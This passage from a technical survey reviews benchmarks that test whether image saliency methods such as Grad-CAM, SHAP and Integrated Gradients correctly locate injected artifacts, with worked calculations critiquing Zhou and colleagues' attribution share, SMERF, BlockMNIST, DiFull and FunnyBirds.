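The experimenter chooses the joint effective region before looking at any image or label, so its boundary, like that of a fixed-size box, contains no information about either.

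The pixels outside the region also keep their original values. At r = 0.5, the new label is independent of the original photograph, so it has no mutual information with these pixels. In symbols, I(Ŷ; X_out) = 0, where Ŷ is the new label and X_out the pixels outside the region. Feature independence then holds by construction, without any assumption about what the network can recognise.

This depends on how the images are processed. Some programs rescale each photograph by its own average brightness. A white watermark would raise that average and slightly darken every other pixel, giving the network a clue outside the region. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by normalising their photographs with fixed statistics from ImageNet.

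### The attribution share

To score a map, Zhou and colleagues calculate the share of the total attribution that lies in a set of pixels F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. Because the formula uses absolute values, evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. Dividing by the total removes differences in scale, which had distorted BAM's model contrast score. If a map's absolute scores add up to 500 and those in the joint effective region add up to 345, the share is 69%.

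For a map of random scores, this share equals the region's share of the image, as it did for the fixed box. A map that gave every pixel the same score would do no better, so a method can't succeed by marking everything. A January 2022 MIT News article about the research, *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, gives the random baseline as 50%, which is correct only for regions that cover half of the image.

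### Five artifacts on photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues wanted a task on which a network would seem to do surprisingly well until someone noticed that it was exploiting an artifact. They chose the four pairs of bird species that a ResNet-34 network most often confused in a Caltech-UCSD collection, then gathered 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The task is hard without artifacts. A ResNet-34 recognised only 40 of the 100 fish crows in the test set and mistook 37 for common ravens.

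They added one of five artifacts, each of which could get into a collection of photographs by accident. For example, a moving camera can cause blurring, and a faulty conversion between colour formats can shift hues.

| Artifact | Change to the image | Joint effective region | Visibility levels tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | blurs the outer part | everything outside a circle | blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
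| Brightness | dims the centre | a circle | maximum dimming of 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Hue | shifts colours in a wave pattern | a vertical stripe | maximum shift of 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Noise | gives some pixels random colours | a vertical stripe | 2 to 10% of the pixels |
| Watermark | adds "IMG" and four random digits | a rectangle | font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

The five saliency methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For SHAP, Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many baseline images instead of using a single black one. Their baselines were all 200 test images.

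For the main experiment, they trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a random pair of similar species with a random artifact. They set r to 0.5 and gave the artifact only to images with the positive label. In 70% of the runs, the network exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images. They evaluated the saliency methods on these networks and expected shares close to 100%, whatever the size of the region.

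### How much the maps marked

None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region has about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it (0.69/0.40 compared with 0.31/0.60). SHAP's 69% is clearly better than chance, but only about halfway from the random baseline of 40% to a perfect score.

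SHAP's success also depended strongly on the type of artifact, and the other methods did well on some types and badly on others. According to MIT News, most methods barely reached the random baseline and some fell below it in some cases. The variation is a serious practical problem because a developer searching for an unknown artifact can't pick the method that works for that type.

The maps often detected a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network looks for the watermark and predicts "negative" by default if it finds none. To see why this is hard for a saliency method, suppose a ReLU unit responds to watermarks. In an image without a watermark, the unit's input is well below zero, so its output is zero. A small change to any pixel leaves the output at zero, so the gradient through this unit is zero throughout the region where the watermark would have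 been. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the network used that region.

LIME has a similar difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because it hides parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't add one. SHAP should have an advantage because roughly half of its baseline images contain the artifact, so its comparison includes the change from a marked region to an unmarked one.

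These failures could mislead someone about a negative prediction. If a network classified a patient as healthy because the X-ray had no timestamp, a map that highlighted the lungs would wrongly suggest that the prediction had a medical basis.

### Training progress and visibility

Zhou and colleagues also computed the attribution share at several points during training. They reasoned that a network must rely more on the artifact as its accuracy rises, so the share should rise too. It rose most consistently for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations of method and artifact, the increase was slight or erratic.

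This expectation need not hold, because accuracy can improve without any change in which pixels matter. Suppose that a network's score for the positive class is w(x) + b, where w(x) is 5 if the image has a watermark and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The network predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. With b = 1, it predicts "positive" for every image and is right half the time, whereas with b = −1 it is always right. The gradient is the same in both cases, so a correct gradient map is also the same. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence against a method, although it would be surprising if every network improved only in this way.

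Another experiment used 100 networks, trained in groups of five. Each group used one type of artifact in one region of the image, and each network in the group was trained with the artifact at a different level of visibility. SHAP's share increased with the font size of the watermark, but no other combination of method and artifact showed a consistent trend. Larger letters also cover more of the rectangle, so SHAP may have responded to the number of altered pixels as much as to their visibility.

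The trend with SHAP is the opposite of what a developer would want. Developers can find a large watermark by looking through the photographs, so they need a saliency method mainly for artifacts they would overlook. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods meets this need.

### Sharing the credit with the photograph

Random labels make the ground truth clear, but real artifacts usually appear alongside real evidence. To study this case, Zhou and colleagues used six values of r from 0.5 to 1. For each artifact and value of r, they trained two networks on similar species and two on clearly different ones, such as a common tern and a fish crow. All 120 networks had over 95% accuracy.

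Above r = 0.5, a network can use both the bird and the artifact, so there is no obvious correct share. Zhou and colleagues derived a lower bound from the Shapley value by treating the pixels in the joint effective region, M, and the original content outside it, O, as two players in a game. Let a(F) be the network's expected accuracy when it has access only to F. Since M can come either first or second, its Shapley value is

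v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅)] + ½[a(M, O) − a(O)].

A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with both players and, if the classes are equally common, 0.5 with neither. The artifact determines the new label, so a(M) is also 1. The original content can't beat the cap, so a(O) is at most r. This gives

v(M) ≥ ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − r) = 0.75 − r/2.

The two players' values add up to the total gain in accuracy, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing the bound on v(M) by this total gives the artifact a share of at least 1.5 − r and the rest of the image at most r − 0.5. At r = 0.7, v(M) is at least 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the artifact's share is at least 80%.

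The networks' shares often violated this bound. With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as it should. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for images that had the watermark. With other artifacts, even SHAP hardly responded to r. The shares also did not differ clearly between similar and different species, although a network should be able to use the bird more when the species are easy to tell apart.

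### What the bound measures

The definition of a(F) determines how strict the bound is. Zhou and colleagues treat all images with the same F as indistinguishable, and compare the network's prediction for one of these images with the label of another. This avoids blacking out the rest of the image, which would create the kind of out-of-distribution image they object to.

For a perfect network, this definition gives a stronger result than the published bound. Such a network outputs each image's new label. If the original content identifies the species, two images with the same original content have the same new label with probability r² + (1 − r)², because the labels match only if the experimenter kept both or flipped both. At r = 0.7, that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the artifact's share is 1.5 − 0.58 = 0.92, or 92%.

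| r | Published minimum share, 1.5 − r | Share for a perfect network by the same definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

A method that gave the artifact 85% at r = 0.7 would satisfy the published bound but not the definition behind it.

At r = 1, the bound has the opposite problem and can be too high. Consider a network that recognises every bird and ignores the watermark. All images with a watermark have the same label, and the network classifies them all correctly, so a(M) is 1 by this definition. The watermark's share is then 50%, although it has no influence on the network. A correct saliency map would give it 0% and violate the bound.

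The definition therefore partly measures how much information the data contain about the label, while a saliency map should show what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a(M) is counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. Violations are most informative near r = 0.5, where a network can't reach high accuracy without using the artifact. Near r = 1, a violation may mean only that the network used the bird instead.

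### Is a share of 100% a fair target?

The main experiment avoids this difficulty by using r = 0.5, but some correct maps would still score below 100%. In a ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's grid has 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose the artifact is a stripe 32 pixels wide that lines up with one column of cells, and Grad-CAM marks only that column. Enlarging the grid by linear interpolation spreads the column over 64 pixels, with the highest values in the middle. Only 75% of the map's total then lies in the stripe, though the loss is smaller for wider regions.

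Testing the gradient this way is a problem because a highly accurate network can still be slightly sensitive to pixels outside the injected feature. Suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels, each with a gradient of 0.1, so that changing all of them from black to white raises the score by 10. Another 10,000 pixels have gradients of 0.001, half of them positive and half negative. The absolute gradients add up to 10 in each group, so a correct gradient map gives the watermark a share of 50%. But if the other pixels vary independently in brightness with a standard deviation of 0.3, their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the watermark decides practically every prediction.

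Zhou and colleagues argue that other pixels can "distract" a network with 95% accuracy only in the few cases it gets wrong. That is true of the network's answers, but the attribution share adds up the scores of individual pixels, including those for tiny effects that cancel out or never change an answer.

Resolution and small residual gradients can keep a map's share below 100%, so the shortfall is a poor measure of a method's error. A share near the random baseline is hard to explain this way. The stripe covers 14% of the image, and the imperfect Grad-CAM map still reaches 75%. In the gradient example, the watermark makes up 1% of the pixels and gets half of the total. Both maps would clearly direct a viewer to the artifact.

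### The networks that failed to learn

Zhou and colleagues had to exclude the 30% of runs that didn't exceed 95% accuracy, because other pixels might have influenced those networks more than the artifacts did. But the exclusion probably favours artifacts that are easy to learn. If faint artifacts caused most of the failures, and saliency methods also struggle with faint artifacts, the published averages overstate how well the methods work. The visibility experiment gives only limited support for this, since visibility made a consistent difference only for SHAP with watermarks.

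Some of the excluded networks could still have been useful. At r = 0.5, a network that did not use the artifact would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of classifying at least 65% of 200 images correctly. A network might reach 75% accuracy by detecting the watermark in only half of the positive images. In those images, a correct saliency map would mark the watermark's region.

The success rate also differs between experiments. All 120 networks in the experiment with varying r passed 95%, including the 20 trained at r = 0.5. If each of those 20 had a 70% chance of passing, the probability of all 20 passing would be 0.08%. The artifacts in that experiment were therefore probably larger or more visible, so its shares aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiment.

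### How far random labels resemble a real task

With random labels and no pretraining, little in the training would teach a network about birds. It becomes a detector for a single artifact, while a network for diagnosing cancer would contain many detectors for real signs of disease. A saliency method might do better on the simpler network because fewer features could be important. Zhou and colleagues call their experiments "unit tests", the programming term for checks of one small part of a program.

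The design also requires an artifact confined to part of the image. Booth told MIT News that networks may exploit properties that people can't perceive, such as an image's resolution. A change in resolution can affect every pixel, in which case the joint effective region would be the entire image and every map would have a share of 100%.

The image experiments test only whether a map marks a feature that the network needs. Zhou and colleagues also require that a map give little importance to features unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, but they tested this only on text. In one set of beer reviews, the choice between "a" and "the" in the second half of a review determined its label, while the choice in the first half was random. The networks were over 97% accurate. Some researchers read a network's attention weights as the importance of each word. On average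 over 11 training runs, the decisive articles received 12.0% of the total attention weight and the irrelevant ones received 12.6%. Each group made up about 4% of the words.

The same question matters for images. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that watermarks can attract attribution even in networks trained without them, so a high share of attribution on a watermark may be due partly to its appearance. An experimenter could check this by comparing two models, as in BAM, with the second trained on watermarks placed at random.

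Such a comparison would also improve the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend. In a dry run, before examining their real model, developers train another that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned saliency method highlights that feature.

### An objection about partial use

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to this approach in *AttributionLab*. They write that some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, design a dataset, train a network on it and assume that the network has learned the intended connection. They point out that a network trained to recognise squares might use only the corners. To demonstrate the problem, they placed informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of images, and the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. They conclude that a researcher must set the network's weights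 by hand to know which features it uses.

The objection is stronger against benchmarks that require a map to mark every informative pixel than against the attribution share at r = 0.5. If a network reads only the letters "IMG" and ignores the digits, a map that marks only the letters still has a share of 100%, because the whole watermark lies inside the region. The accuracy cap shows only that the network uses something in the region, which is all the share requires.

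However, a map that marked only the digits would also have a share of 100%, although the network ignores them. The benchmark detects importance placed outside the region, but it doesn't detect errors within it. This matters most when the region is large. If it covers 40% of the image, a map with a share of 100% can still mark the wrong pixels anywhere in that area.

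## 2021 to 2023: synthetic images and isolated regions

Random labels make a photograph useless to the network, but the photograph remains in the image. Experimenters can also draw the whole image, or rewire the network so that part of the image can't affect its output. Either way, they no longer have to assume that a feature's surroundings are uninformative, but the test is less like real use.

### Letters and boxes

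*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark that addresses a gap in earlier ones, which tested networks that rely on a single region. A network that detects baseball bats might instead rely on a batter together with a glove, and a correct map would then mark both and leave out the bat. SMERF's images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small one of 4 × 4. The objects appear at random positions and never overlap.

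The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 12 groups of images. The label follows one of seven rules. Kim and colleagues call the first two rules simple, because one object determines the label, and call the other five complex.

| Rule | Label | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 for A, 1 for B | 100% |
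| 3 | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 97% |
| 4 | With the small box, 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without the small box, 0 for A, 1 for B | 95% |
| 5 | With the large box, 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without the large box, 0 for A, 1 for B | 91% |
| 6 | With the small box, 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it, 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 90% |
| 7 | With the large box, 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it, 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 92% |

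Each network was tested on 400 or 500 new images from each group to verify that it had learned its rule. Many groups differ by just one object. For example, a network trained on rule 3 should give the same answer for both boxes with an A, both boxes with a B, and both boxes alone. High accuracy in all three groups shows that the letter doesn't change the answer. But in a group with 90% accuracy, the network departs from the rule in one image out of ten, so the rule is the wrong reference for those images. The test also checks only the network's answers, so a letter could still shift the score without being detected.

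Kim and colleagues scored each map by the shares of its total attribution on the relevant and irrelevant objects. A map succeeds if the relevant share is above 50% and fails if the irrelevant share is larger than the relevant share. They also report overlap, but preferred these shares. To compute overlap, they keep only as many of the highest-scored pixels as the relevant object contains. Suppose a map gives each pixel of the relevant object a score of 1, each pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8 and the background almost nothing. All the kept pixels lie on the relevant object, so the overlap is perfect, although 24% of the map's total attribution is on the irrelevant object.

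### Simple and complex rules

They tested ten methods, or 15 counting variants. These include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among each unit's inputs. The table gives the average share on the relevant objects.

| Methods | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | below 50% | still low |
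| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | above 50% | around 50% |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | above 50% | a larger drop |

Even when the rule was simple and stayed the same, the share fell as more objects appeared in the image. One variant of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group for both simple rules. With complex rules, only one variant of LRP succeeded in every group, and only for rule 3. The drop from simple to complex rules also occurred with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

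The black background gave some methods an advantage in the simple case. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiply by the image, so they give every black pixel a score of zero. If the large box is the only object, their maps put 100% of their total on it, even for an untrained network. The gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation don't multiply by the image, and they can respond to black pixels where an object could have appeared. Their low scores are therefore partly due to the test's design. Only the images with several objects test whether methods like gradient times input identify the relevant one.

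For some of the complex rules, the ground truth is also open to dispute. Under rule 5, for example, the network should answer 0 for an image with the large box and an A, and also for either object alone. The rule doesn't cover empty images, so the output for an empty image, u, is unknown. Whichever object is added first changes the output from u to 0, and adding the other changes nothing, so each object's Shapley value is −u/2. If u isn't zero, a correct Shapley map gives the box half of the total. SMERF counts only the box as relevant, so this map misses the threshold.

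The result is clearer for an image with the large box and a B. The letter alone now gives 1, while the box alone and both together give 0. If u is 0.5, the letter's Shapley value is 0.25 and the box's is −0.75, so the box should get 75% of the total absolute value. Thirteen of the 15 variants had their lowest share in this group, and most gave the letter more than the box, which is wrong by either standard. The absence of the small box also matters, because adding it would change the answer to 1, but the ground truth has no region for it.

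Kim and colleagues also present evidence that doesn't depend on the location of the ground truth. They show Integrated Gradients maps of the same four images for networks trained on each of the seven rules. The maps highlight almost every object under every rule, so a user couldn't tell from them which rule a network had learned. The large box even looks most important for a network that uses only the letter.

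### Stadiums behind the boxes

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the networks still classified 93 to 99% of the images correctly. But in the worst group for each saliency method, the share of attribution on the relevant objects was far below 50%, even with simple rules. They conclude that scores on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit on how well these methods can do in realistic scenes.

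That conclusion is plausible, but some of the drop probably comes from the measure. Methods that multiply by pixel values give black backgrounds a score of zero, an advantage they lose on photographs. The threshold is also strict for small objects, because the large box covers only 100 of 4,096 pixels. If each of its pixels scored 20 times as high as a background pixel, the box would stand out in the map but have only 33% of the total score. Kim and colleagues also compared the average score per pixel, which removes the effect of an object's size. On black backgrounds, irrelevant objects still scored higher than relevant ones in some groups, by larger margins when the rules were complex.

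SMERF doesn't need to assume that scenery is unrelated to the label, because only the three objects can carry information about the label. The drawback is that its images have no textures, shadows or partly hidden objects, and the possible kinds of evidence in them are few enough to list.

### A digit beside a decoy

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used an even simpler rule and still found that gradients marked the wrong place. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, which looks the same for both labels. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

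The null block is a decoy, since its lines resemble the strokes of a digit. It is also a fixed rectangle, so its shape can't reveal the digit the way the outline of a cropped dog reveals the dog. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions.

Even so, the gradient maps of standard networks marked both blocks, whether the network was ResNet-18 or a simpler, fully connected one. Shah and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause errors. The gradients of these robust networks marked the digit and left the null block nearly blank.

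Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage. A network trained on digits in either position has to respond to both, so its gradient for one image also marks the place where other images have their digit. To test this explanation, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients marked only the digit. They also ruled out leftovers from the random initial weights as the cause, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

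Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked both blocks when the digit's position varied in training, but only the digit when its position was fixed or the network was robust.

### How feature leakage arises

A simplified dataset from the same paper makes the mechanism easy to calculate. Each "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are zero. The model

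f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five, whichever number carries the signal. The gradient correctly leaves out the places where the signal never occurs, but it can't identify the place where the signal is now.

A linear model has the same gradient for every image, but a network with a hidden layer could have a gradient that highlights the signal's position in each image. Shah and colleagues prove that standard training need not produce such a network. They show that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the classifiers with the largest margin (the widest gap between the two classes) has an equally large gradient at every possible signal position and zero gradient elsewhere. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

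The example also suggests why robust training helps. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, the linear model's score for a +1 image can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. A model can resist this by ignoring small values:

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)], summed over the first five numbers.

Its score for the same image is 0.65, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.30. Its gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 at the other four positions, because small changes at those four have no effect. Shah and colleagues found this gradient pattern in networks they had trained to resist changes of 0.35. They did not determine how adversarial training suppresses the leakage in real images.

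### An error of the map or of its reader?

The leaked gradient correctly measures the score's sensitivity to the pixels of the null block, since changing them so that they began to form a digit could alter the score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this seems natural in hindsight. But they object that a user who sees the null block highlighted will think the square in it affected the prediction, which it didn't.

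In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the same map would have received a full score, because the joint effective region would cover both blocks. Both benchmarks represent the network accurately, but they differ in whether a correct map should mark only the evidence that is present or also the places where the network would have responded to other evidence.

Feature leakage is easy to confuse with outline leakage, but they need different fixes. Outline leakage is a fault in the test images, which an experimenter can correct by changing the region. Feature leakage occurs even though the null block contains no information about the label, so removing clues from the surroundings won't prevent it.

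BlockMNIST has the same null pattern in every image, so it doesn't need to assume that the rest of the image is unrelated to the label, but it lacks natural variation. To test whether the problem extends to photographs, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only those with the smallest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping the pixels with the smallest gradients led to higher accuracy when the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels. For robust networks, keeping the pixels with the largest gradients did better. These results agree with those from BlockMNIST but can't confirm that feature leakage is the cause. The experiment also shares ROAR's weakness of testing new networks rather than the original ones.

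In a separate test using SMERF, Kim and colleagues found that robust training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad with simple rules, but all methods still did worse with complex ones.

### Grids of whole photographs

Tiling photographs into a grid keeps natural images without cropping any objects. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), an early example, describes mosaics of four photographs in random positions, two from a target class and two from other classes. The mosaics measure 448 × 448 pixels, so each photograph keeps the resolution used to train the network. The score is the share of a map's importance on the two photographs of the target class, so a uniform map scores 50%.

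*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds measures that also use negative scores, where a method provides them. It also uses training images, which the 2021 version excluded from the mosaics, to keep each tile's content within the training distribution. The network has still never seen four photographs side by side, however.

The Grid Pointing Game is similar but uses each class only once. If A⁺(p) is the positive attribution of pixel p, the score for a tile is

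L = Σ A⁺(p) over the tile / Σ A⁺(p) over the whole grid.

For a 2 × 2 grid, a uniform map scores 25% and a map confined to the right tile scores 100%.

Whole tiles have no revealing outlines, but a map's score depends on another independence assumption, that the other photographs contain no evidence for the class. This assumption fails in an example from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), where a grid contains dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The second dog raises the network's score for the first dog's class, so a map that marks both dogs is correct but loses points.

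### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues solved this by changing the network. In their test DiFull, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The score for the top-left class therefore depends only on the top-left tile, so any attribution to the other tiles is wrong.

A less strict version, DiPart, processes the whole grid at once but gives each tile its own classifier, which uses only the activations at that tile's position. Pixels just outside a tile can still have some influence on its classifier, because each activation depends on an area of the image that can extend past the tile's border. The two versions gave very similar results. A longer paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), uses the same three settings.

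They ran the tests on VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right photograph belonged to the same class as the top-left one, so a method that marks everything resembling the class would mark both.

Saliency methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, whose activations already show where the object is, while Integrated Gradients works back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues compared all methods at the same layers. The table gives the general pattern for an ordinary network at two layers, and for DiFull with each method at its usual layer.

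| Method | Ordinary network, pixels | Ordinary network, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | near chance | weak | almost perfect |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | near chance | very good | almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | often below chance | very good | marks both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | good for about half the images | very good | almost perfect |
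| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM performed about equally well at the last layer. BAM had compared Grad-CAM at that layer with other methods at the pixels, so part of Grad-CAM's lead in BAM may have come from the choice of layer.

Noise explains much of the remaining difference. When Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps, neighbouring positive and negative scores partly cancelled, and the rest was concentrated on the right tile. With enough blur on VGG11, these maps scored higher than last-layer Grad-CAM maps. A moderate amount raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring helped much less with gradient times input on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales and centres activations, and adding it to VGG11 produced the same failure.

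### What a disconnected tile can prove

Grad-CAM errs in DiFull because it averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. Suppose one channel has an activation of 1 on each of the two photographs of the class and 0 on the others. The score depends only on the top-left tile, so the channel's gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three tiles. Grad-CAM multiplies all the activations by the average, 0.25, so both photographs receive 0.25, although one of them can't affect the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives 1 to the top-left photograph and 0 to the other.

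The error certainly occurs in the rewired network, but it may not occur in the original. An ordinary ResNet-18 averages its last activations over the whole image before classifying them, so a channel's gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information.

The almost perfect scores are also less impressive because the gradient with respect to a disconnected tile is exactly zero, so a method that passes gradients backward can't mark it. Random numbers multiplied by the gradient would also score 100%. Guided backpropagation passes too, even though it did poorly in the weight randomisation tests.

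A high score also can't confirm that a map marks the right pixels within the correct tile. If the top-left photograph shows a dog on grass, the network may use the dog's face, its collar or the grass, and disconnecting the other tiles doesn't show which. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Disconnecting a region guarantees that it has no influence, but whether the network uses a connected region, and which parts of it, depends on training. DiFull therefore removes the need to assume that the other tiles are uninformative, but it tests a network that nobody would use in practice.

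### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds rendered from 3D models to test what matters within an object. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Removing a part means rendering the bird again without it, which leaves no hole. Half of the training images had a random number of parts removed, so incomplete birds were not out-of-distribution. Networks classified birds without any parts no better than chance, which confirms that the background did not reveal the species.

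Hesse and colleagues measured each part's importance by how much the species score fell when they removed that part. They compared this ranking of the five parts with the saliency map's ranking. The table converts their published scores to average rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
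| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The methods were better at finding important parts than at ranking them. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the networks' predictions stayed the same for 86 to 94% of the birds. Of the 24 combinations of network and method tested, the one with the best overall score used BagNet. This network classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, which makes its predictions easier to explain with a saliency map.

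The reference ranking no longer requires the surroundings of a part to be uninformative, but it assumes that each part contributes on its own. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one may barely change the score, and both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because a saliency map also gives each part a separate score. They suggest that the low correlations may be due to this limit of saliency maps as well as to errors in the methods.

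The birds also lack the texture and variety of real photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. In SMERF, however, stadium photographs sharply lowered the scores. The difference may come from the measures. In SMERF, any attribution on the background reduces the object's share of the total, but background attribution does not affect a ranking of five bird parts.

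## 2022 to 2024: artifacts unknown to the user and planted triggers

Most of the tests so far score saliency maps for images that contain the injected feature, and the experimenter knows where it is. A developer who takes over someone else's network has neither advantage. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose network diagnoses knee arthritis from a tag the hospital printed on the X-rays. They ask whether an explanation of the network's output would reveal this to someone who had never thought about tags.

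### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

They used hand X-rays in five age groups (12,282 for training), knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis (5,778 for training) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added the text tag "MGH" or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background, in every training image of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hands). They trained five networks for each setting.

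To check that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that the network then assigned to the marked class. If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

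This check is more direct than the accuracy tests in BAM, and it doesn't require random labels. It shows that the tag can override the rest of the image. But in an X-ray of a pre-puberty hand, the bones may also contribute to the output, so a reference mask that covers only the tag may be too strict.

### Spurious and normal networks compared

Adebayo and colleagues again used SSIM to compare maps. A developer who suspects the tag will look at the map of a tagged image, so one measure compares the spurious network's map with a mask of the tag. The same comparison for the normal network tests for false alarms. That network ignores the tag, so its score should be low. A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may see only untagged images, so the "cause-for-concern" measure compares the two networks' maps of the same untagged image. If the maps look alike, the developer can't tell from them that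 the spurious network relies on the tag.

| Method | Hands: spurious network and mask | Hands: normal network and mask | Dogs: spurious network and mask | Dogs: normal network and mask | Hands without tag: both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
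| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They conclude that the methods can detect a visible artifact that the user already suspects, but also tend to mark the tag when the network ignores it, which undermines the first finding. On the dogs, a normal network's gradient map matches the mask better than a spurious network's, and with the other methods the two networks' scores differ by only 0.02 to 0.07. The mask for a tag is mostly black, so SSIM again favours dark maps, and the individual scores are a poor guide to whether a map marks the tag. The gap between the networks is more informative, and it is clearly larger on the hands.

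The last column is harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both networks. For the other methods, the similarity is below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. By the logic of the measure, such low similarity should count in their favour, yet the paper concludes that they give no sign of an unknown tag. That may well be true, because the maps of two normal networks might also differ this much if they were trained from different random weights. A developer who has only the spurious network also can't compare its maps with those of a normal one.

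With the blurred background, the match with the mask fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail for artifacts that are hard to see. But if the mask covers the whole background, it has the same weakness as the strict mask for the birds and dogs, which may explain part of the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because an appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blurred hand X-rays under a label that seems to describe the same comparison.

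### Concepts and training images

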